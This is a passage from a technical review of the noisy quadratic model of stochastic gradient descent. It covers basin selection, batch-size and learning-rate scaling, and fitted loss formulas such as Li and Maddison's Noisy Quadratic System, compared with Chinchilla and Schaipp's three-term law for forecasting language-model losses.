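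Their explanation treats SGD as a random process that can move between basins. In the long run, the probability of finding the parameters in a given basin is proportional to

e^(−L/τ) / √(det H),

where L is the loss at the bottom, det H is the product of the curvatures there and τ is proportional to η/B. Suppose that, in one dimension, a deep basin has L = 0 and a curvature of 100, while a wide basin has L = 0.1 and a curvature of 1. At τ = 0.1, the wide basin is 3.7 times as likely as the deep one. At τ = 0.01, the deep one is about 2,200 times as likely.

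The theory makes strong assumptions: infinitesimal steps, enough time to reach the long-run distribution and, for plain SGD, equal noise in every direction. The last of these conflicts with the evidence that noise follows curvature. The experiment also compared runs with equal numbers of steps, so the run with the largest batch used about 160 billion tokens and the run with the smallest used about 10 billion. A fixed noisy quadratic already predicts a lower loss for the larger batch, because a larger batch lowers the steady-state risk, but it does not predict the difference in width.

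Meterez and colleagues argue that any tendency of noise to favour flat regions must be weak by the end of training, because a quadratic with fixed curvature tracks the loss well then. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that the quadratic failed when they kept the learning rate constant. The two findings are compatible because the quadratic fits late in runs with learning-rate decay.

### What a fixed quadratic leaves out

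A fixed quadratic cannot describe feature learning, in which a network forms its own internal representations. Linearizing a network fixes J, the matrix of output derivatives, so training can only recombine the features that J already contains. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) connects progressive sharpening with how a network's internal representations evolve.

The effect on training time can be large. One example is a network with two weights, u and v, whose output is uv and whose target is 1. When it is trained on the loss ½(uv − 1)² from u = v = 0.1 with η = 0.1, its output passes 0.8 after 31 steps. The same network linearized at the starting point would take 799 steps. The Gauss-Newton curvature, u² + v², grows from 0.02 at the start to 1.65 by step 31, so an almost flat direction becomes steep. Step counts that depend on slow progress along flat directions, such as the 6,700 noiseless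 steps in the 1/i example, are therefore unreliable for networks that learn features.

### Which predictions can survive

Linear learning-rate scaling and perfect scaling for SGD can hold even while the curvature changes. For small steps, two runs with the same η/B behave alike after the same number of examples on any quadratic. They therefore reach the next quadratic in the chain at about the same place, and the argument applies again. It breaks down for batches so large that η nears the stability limit, because the curvature then depends on η.

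Experiments by Zhou, Sun and colleagues fit this reasoning. Partway through training, they divided η by 16, multiplied B by 16, or divided η by four and multiplied B by four. All three changes reduce η/B sixteenfold, and the loss curves were nearly identical. Dividing η by four alone gave a different curve. Theory does not predict such close agreement here, because these runs used AdamW and the analysis behind Seesaw implies that η and B trade off differently for Adam.

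They also raised the batch size two- or fourfold at various points, and the loss curves eventually merged no matter when the increase came. They say their theory cannot fully explain this. The noisy quadratic model suggests that the curves merge because the average path of the parameters does not depend on B and the effect of the earlier batch size soon disappears along steep directions. Increasing the batch size late therefore saves data. A run that grew its batches to 7.8M tokens reached nearly the same loss as one that used 7.8M throughout, with about a quarter of the tokens.

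On a noisy quadratic, averaging the weights of a constant-rate run can replace learning-rate decay. Averaging also replaced decay in the language-model experiments of *Anytime Pretraining*, even though local quadratics track constant-rate runs poorly. A correct prediction from the quadratic model is therefore weak evidence that the loss is quadratic.

Predictions of the critical batch size are more sensitive to changes in curvature. For SGD, the estimate (Σ c_i)/(h_1 × target loss) rises if h_1 falls and the noise does not fall with it. Early flattening could therefore contribute to the rapid early growth in critical batch size that Merrill and colleagues measured. In a fixed quadratic, all of that growth would have to come from the falling loss.

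### Overfitting

The model assumes fresh data, so it cannot represent a network that memorizes its training examples while its test loss rises. It also cannot be used to determine whether the wide basins that training with small batches tends to reach lead to better predictions on new data. Kalra and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed, with flatter solutions generalizing better in some settings and worse in others.

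## Can a fitted noisy quadratic predict language-model losses?

Most uses of the noisy quadratic model assume the curvatures and noise and calculate the loss from them. In May 2026, Li and Maddison instead trained small language models, searched for the curvatures and noise that best reproduced the measured losses, and used them to forecast the losses of much larger runs. Their Noisy Quadratic System predicts the final test loss from the number of parameters d, the batch size B and the number of updates t.

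They compared it with the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. That formula uses only d and the number of training tokens N. With constants from a later refit, it is

loss = 1.82 + 482/d^0.348 + 2,085/N^0.366.

For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the last two terms are each about 0.36 and the predicted loss is 2.53. The prediction is the same whether those tokens come in ten thousand large batches or a million small ones.

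### Four sources of loss

The noisy quadratic of 2019 cannot forecast the effect of model size. Every added direction brings some starting loss with it, so a bigger model has a higher loss, whereas bigger language models have lower losses. Li and Maddison's solution is a quadratic with infinitely many directions, of which a model with d parameters trains only the d steepest. The expected loss is then

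loss = E + Σ_(i>d) P i^(−b) + Σ_(i≤d) P i^(−b) (1 − x_i)^(2t) + Σ_(i≤d) [1 − (1 − x_i)^(2t)] × V i^(−r) / (B(2 − x_i)),

where x_i = Q i^(−a) is the learning rate times the curvature, ηh_i. The four terms are:

- **Irreducible loss:** E is the lowest loss that any model of this type could reach. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- **Untrained directions:** Directions beyond the d-th keep their starting loss forever. Their total falls as d^(−(b−1)), and b has to be above 1 or the total is infinite.
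- **Initialization error:** This is the starting loss that t updates have not yet removed from the trained directions.
- **Noise:** Each trained direction approaches its steady-state risk, as in the ordinary model. The noise variances c_i have their own exponent, r.

For long runs, the formula without the noise term behaves much like Chinchilla's, with one power law in model size and another in training time.

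According to the values fitted to runs with Adam, training a model with 10 million parameters removes about 60% of the loss even in its flattest direction after 7,000 updates, and about 98% after 30,000. From then on, only more parameters or a larger batch can lower the predicted loss much.

### Fitting the formula

The formula has seven unknown numbers: E, P, b, Q, a, V and r. Li and Maddison fitted them to measured test losses, without measuring a Hessian. Evaluating the formula takes under a second even for billions of directions, and fitting from 1,000 starting points took less than five minutes.

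The main set of runs trained Pythia-like transformers with up to 2 billion parameters on web text, using Adam and cosine decay. Some of the fitting runs varied the model size at fixed compute. Others varied the batch size, but only for models with 10 million and 100 million parameters.

The fitted model needed a correction at small batch sizes to account for layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. Doubling the weights that feed into such a layer leaves its output unchanged but halves the gradient. Each step is then half as large while the weights are twice as large, so the weights change by a quarter as much relative to their size. Van Laarhoven proposed in 2017 that the effective learning rate is therefore inversely proportional to the squared length of the weight vector.

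Noisy steps lengthen the weight vector, which lowers the effective learning rate and limits further noise. An ordinary quadratic lacks this brake. Li and Maddison added it by periodically resetting the learning rate to

η(t) = η(0) × s / (expected squared length of the weights at step t),

where s is the squared length at the start. If the squared length grows fourfold, the learning rate falls to a quarter. They set s to 0.02² × d, which matches the usual random initialization. Without the correction, the formula already worked for large batches but not for small ones.

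### Forecasts for larger runs

Li and Maddison tested the forecasts on runs that used more computation than any run in the fit. The table gives the average error in units of 10^(−5).

| Models | What varies | Compute relative to largest fitted run | Chinchilla | Noisy Quadratic System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-like | Model size | 64 to 1,024 times | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| Pythia-like | Batch size | 4 to 16 times | 9.8 | 5.6 |
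| Llama-like | Model size | Up to 6 times | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama-like | Batch size | Up to 6 times | 8.7 | 8.2 |

The error measure is the Huber loss of the difference between predicted and actual log losses. At the threshold used here, a score of 2.5 means the predictions miss the actual loss by about 2.5% on average, and a score of 9.0 means they miss it by about 9%.

The Noisy Quadratic System's advantage across model sizes comes from long extrapolations. It and the Chinchilla formula did about equally well up to about 20 times the computation of the largest fitted run. Chinchilla's forecasts were much worse by 100 times, while the Noisy Quadratic System stayed accurate at 1,000 times. Its error on the new runs was no higher than its error of 2.8 on the fitted runs, so its extra parameters did not lead to overfitting.

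The evidence on batch size is weaker. The test runs used at most 16 times the computation of the largest fitted run, and Chinchilla is a weak baseline because it ignores batch size. On the Llama-like models, the average errors of the noisy quadratic and Chinchilla were nearly equal. But Chinchilla had large errors on some of those runs, so its mean squared error was more than twice as high, at 18.8 × 10^(−3) compared with 8.1 × 10^(−3).

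An error of 2.5% is also large compared with the differences that matter to engineers. At a loss of 3, it is 0.075, while a moderate change in batch size may alter the loss by less than 0.01. The forecasts can still rank the options correctly if the error is similar for all of them.

The range of settings was also narrow. The main experiment used sequences of only 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 3,000 tokens. The runs started from a learning rate of 0.001, so they show the effect of changing the batch size without retuning the learning rate. The formula also leaves out weight decay, which affects the best batch size in practice.

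### Choosing a configuration under limits

Unlike Chinchilla, a formula with d, B and t as separate inputs can account for limits on training time and memory. Li and Maddison approximate the computation of a run by 6 × d × N. They measure training time by d × t, since larger models take longer per update, and memory by B × d. They then calculate the predicted loss for a grid of allowed configurations and choose the one with the lowest.

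If computation is fixed, a time limit sets a minimum batch size. Computation is proportional to d × B × t, so halving the allowed d × t doubles the smallest possible B. Similarly, a memory limit sets a minimum number of updates. The formula is then needed to settle any remaining trade-off, such as between a larger model and more updates.

Li and Maddison tested this with limits on time, memory and data. In all three cases, the chosen configurations were close to the best among real runs. This suggests that the formula ranks configurations better than its average error would imply. However, the test used only 1.6 times the computation of the largest fitted run, so it does not show that the rankings hold over a thousandfold extrapolation.

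### Other formulas with batch size

Li and Maddison describe their system as the first loss model that can handle a changing batch size, but earlier formulas did so too. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) combined power laws in model size and training steps with the hyperbola of McCandlish and colleagues. It converts t updates at batch size B into an equivalent number of noise-free updates,

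t / (1 + B_crit/B),

where the critical batch size B_crit doubles for every 13% fall in the loss. The paper also suggested that a noisy quadratic could explain its learning curves, once someone had characterized the Hessian spectrum.

Su, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws*, estimated the constants of this formula from ten models with at most 60 million parameters. The fitted formula closely predicted the loss of a 33-billion-parameter model after its first 200,000 updates. This is an impressive extrapolation in model size, but all the large models trained on that dataset used batches of about 4 million tokens, so the test provides little evidence about batch size.

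In July 2026, Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposed a simpler formula, the three-term law:

loss = E + A_1 d^(−α) + A_2 B^(−β) + A_3 t^(−γ),

with B in tokens. It does not simulate an optimizer, though its form resembles a bound from optimization theory. In that bound, the error with the best learning rate is at most a constant over √B plus a constant over √t. Schaipp lets the data determine the exponents instead of fixing them at ½.

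For a fixed number of tokens N = Bt, a larger batch shrinks the second term and enlarges the third. The best batch size is where the two effects balance, which makes it proportional to N^(γ/(β+γ)). Schaipp fitted the law to 246 losses from a public collection of training runs, each the best result from a sweep of learning rates. The fit gave β = 0.139 and γ = 0.182, and

best batch size = 0.667 × N^0.566.

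For 10 billion training tokens, this gives a best batch size of about 305,000 tokens. The researchers who produced the runs fitted a rule directly to the best batch sizes, and it gives 297,000.

The three-term law's main practical advantage is that it can be fitted to runs with poorly chosen batch sizes. Schaipp kept only two random batch sizes for each combination of model and data size, which left 28% of the runs. For 100 billion tokens, the law refitted to these runs gives a best batch size of 1.07 million tokens, close to the 1.12 million from all the runs. Fitting a power law directly to the better batch size in each pair gives only 0.58 million.

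The agreement was worse on a second collection of runs, from the OpenEuroLLM project. There the fitted values of β and γ imply that the best batch size grows roughly as the 0.69 power of the amount of data, well above the 0.46 that Ajroldi and colleagues found for OpenEuroLLM models.

The three-term law is also less reliable for the loss itself. Fitted to the public runs, it gave an irreducible loss of practically zero, which is impossible for natural language, while a Chinchilla formula fitted to the best runs in the same collection gave 1.26. With the best batch size at every data size, the three-term law implies that doubling the data removes 5% of the data-dependent loss, compared with 21% under the Chinchilla fit. Schaipp therefore advises against relying on the law to divide computation between model size and data.

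Batch size also has very different effects in the two new formulas. Doubling B halves the steady-state noise in the Noisy Quadratic System, at least before the correction for layer normalization, but lowers the batch term in the three-term law by only 9%. A likely reason is that Schaipp's data include the best learning rate for every batch size, while Li and Maddison did not retune. A small batch does less harm if the learning rate falls with it, so an engineer who retunes should expect smaller penalties for small batches than Li and Maddison's formula predicts.

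### Fitted exponents against measured ones

If the Noisy Quadratic System described the real loss surface, its exponents should match those of a real network. The table compares them with measurements by Meterez and colleagues on a 150-million-parameter language model.

| Exponent | Fitted, Adam with cosine decay | Fitted, SGD with constant rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, a | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.65 (Hessian), 0.96 (Gauss-Newton) |
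| Excess loss, b | 1.12 | 1.14 | 0.3 to 0.6 (Hessian), 0.1 to 0.2 (Gauss-Newton) |
| Noise, r | 1.5 | 2.3 | None |

The fitted values of a are close to the Hessian's exponent and well below the Gauss-Newton matrix's. The match with the Hessian is hard to interpret because the real Hessian has negative curvatures and the fitted quadratic has none. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the more natural comparison for a bowl-shaped loss, but its exponent doesn't match the fitted values.

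The fitted and measured values of b disagree, but the fit requires b to be above 1, so it could not have produced the measured values. The fitted b also refers to the start of training, and the measured b to the end.

The fitted values of r look implausible, although nobody has measured r in a comparable way. Thomas and colleagues found noise and curvature nearly proportional in small networks, at least in steep directions. If noise were exactly proportional to curvature, r would equal a. In the Adam fit, however, the ratio of noise to curvature is about 500 times smaller in the thousandth direction than in the first. In the SGD fit it is about 60,000 times smaller, even though the formula simulates SGD with a constant learning rate.

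The high r does help the formula reproduce the experimental finding that critical batch size depends strongly on the amount of data and only weakly on model size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues found this in transformers, and Li and Maddison report the same in their fitted system. With r = 1.5, the first hundred directions produce about 95% of the steady-state noise, so adding parameters hardly increases it. The fit may match the transformer result by using an incorrect noise spectrum.

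The irreducible loss E also differs between the two fits, at 0.45 with Adam and 1.12 with SGD, although the data and the type of model were the same. If E were a property of the text, it should not depend on the optimizer. The difference probably arises because the loss in untrained directions falls so slowly with model size. In the Adam fit, it falls by only 24% for a tenfold increase in model size. Over a limited range of sizes, such a slow decline is hard to distinguish from a constant, so the data determine the sum of the two terms much better than either term alone.

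### Does a good forecast confirm the mechanism?

Accurate forecasts of new runs are better evidence for a model than a close fit to old ones, but methods with no mechanism can also make accurate forecasts. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict the final loss from a list of settings, including batch size, learning rate and optimizer. It learned from about 3,200 training runs to correct the predictions of a Chinchilla formula. Although nothing in the method represents curvature or gradient noise, its average error was more than 20% lower than Chinchilla's on one collection of runs and more than 40% lower on another. These runs used up to ten times as much computation as any it had learned from.

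A mechanism should also predict the effect of changing a setting that stayed fixed in the fitted runs, such as the learning rate. In the Noisy Quadratic System, doubling the learning rate η doubles Q and V and changes no other constant, so the formula predicts the new loss without refitting.

The formula did badly on this test in Li and Maddison's initial experiments, where changing the initial learning rate altered the predicted loss more than the real one. The fitted values suggest that the quadratic is sensitive to the learning rate. For the Adam runs Q is 0.93, so the steepest direction would start to diverge if the learning rate rose more than about 2.2-fold, unless the layer-normalization correction lowered the rate in time.

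The quadratic's fixed curvature spectrum may be part of the cause. In real networks, the largest curvature often settles at a level that depends on the learning rate, so a higher rate can move training to a flatter region instead of making it diverge. Adam's rescaling of the gradient could also soften the response to a higher rate.

Not every simple model of gradient noise fails in this way. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics* (2025) used one to predict loss curves accurately across several learning-rate schedules. Li and Maddison's formula can also accept a schedule, but they leave open whether it can predict how the best learning rate changes with batch size, model size or training length. Until this is shown, the evidence better supports using the formula to forecast runs with similar settings than treating it as a description of how language models train.
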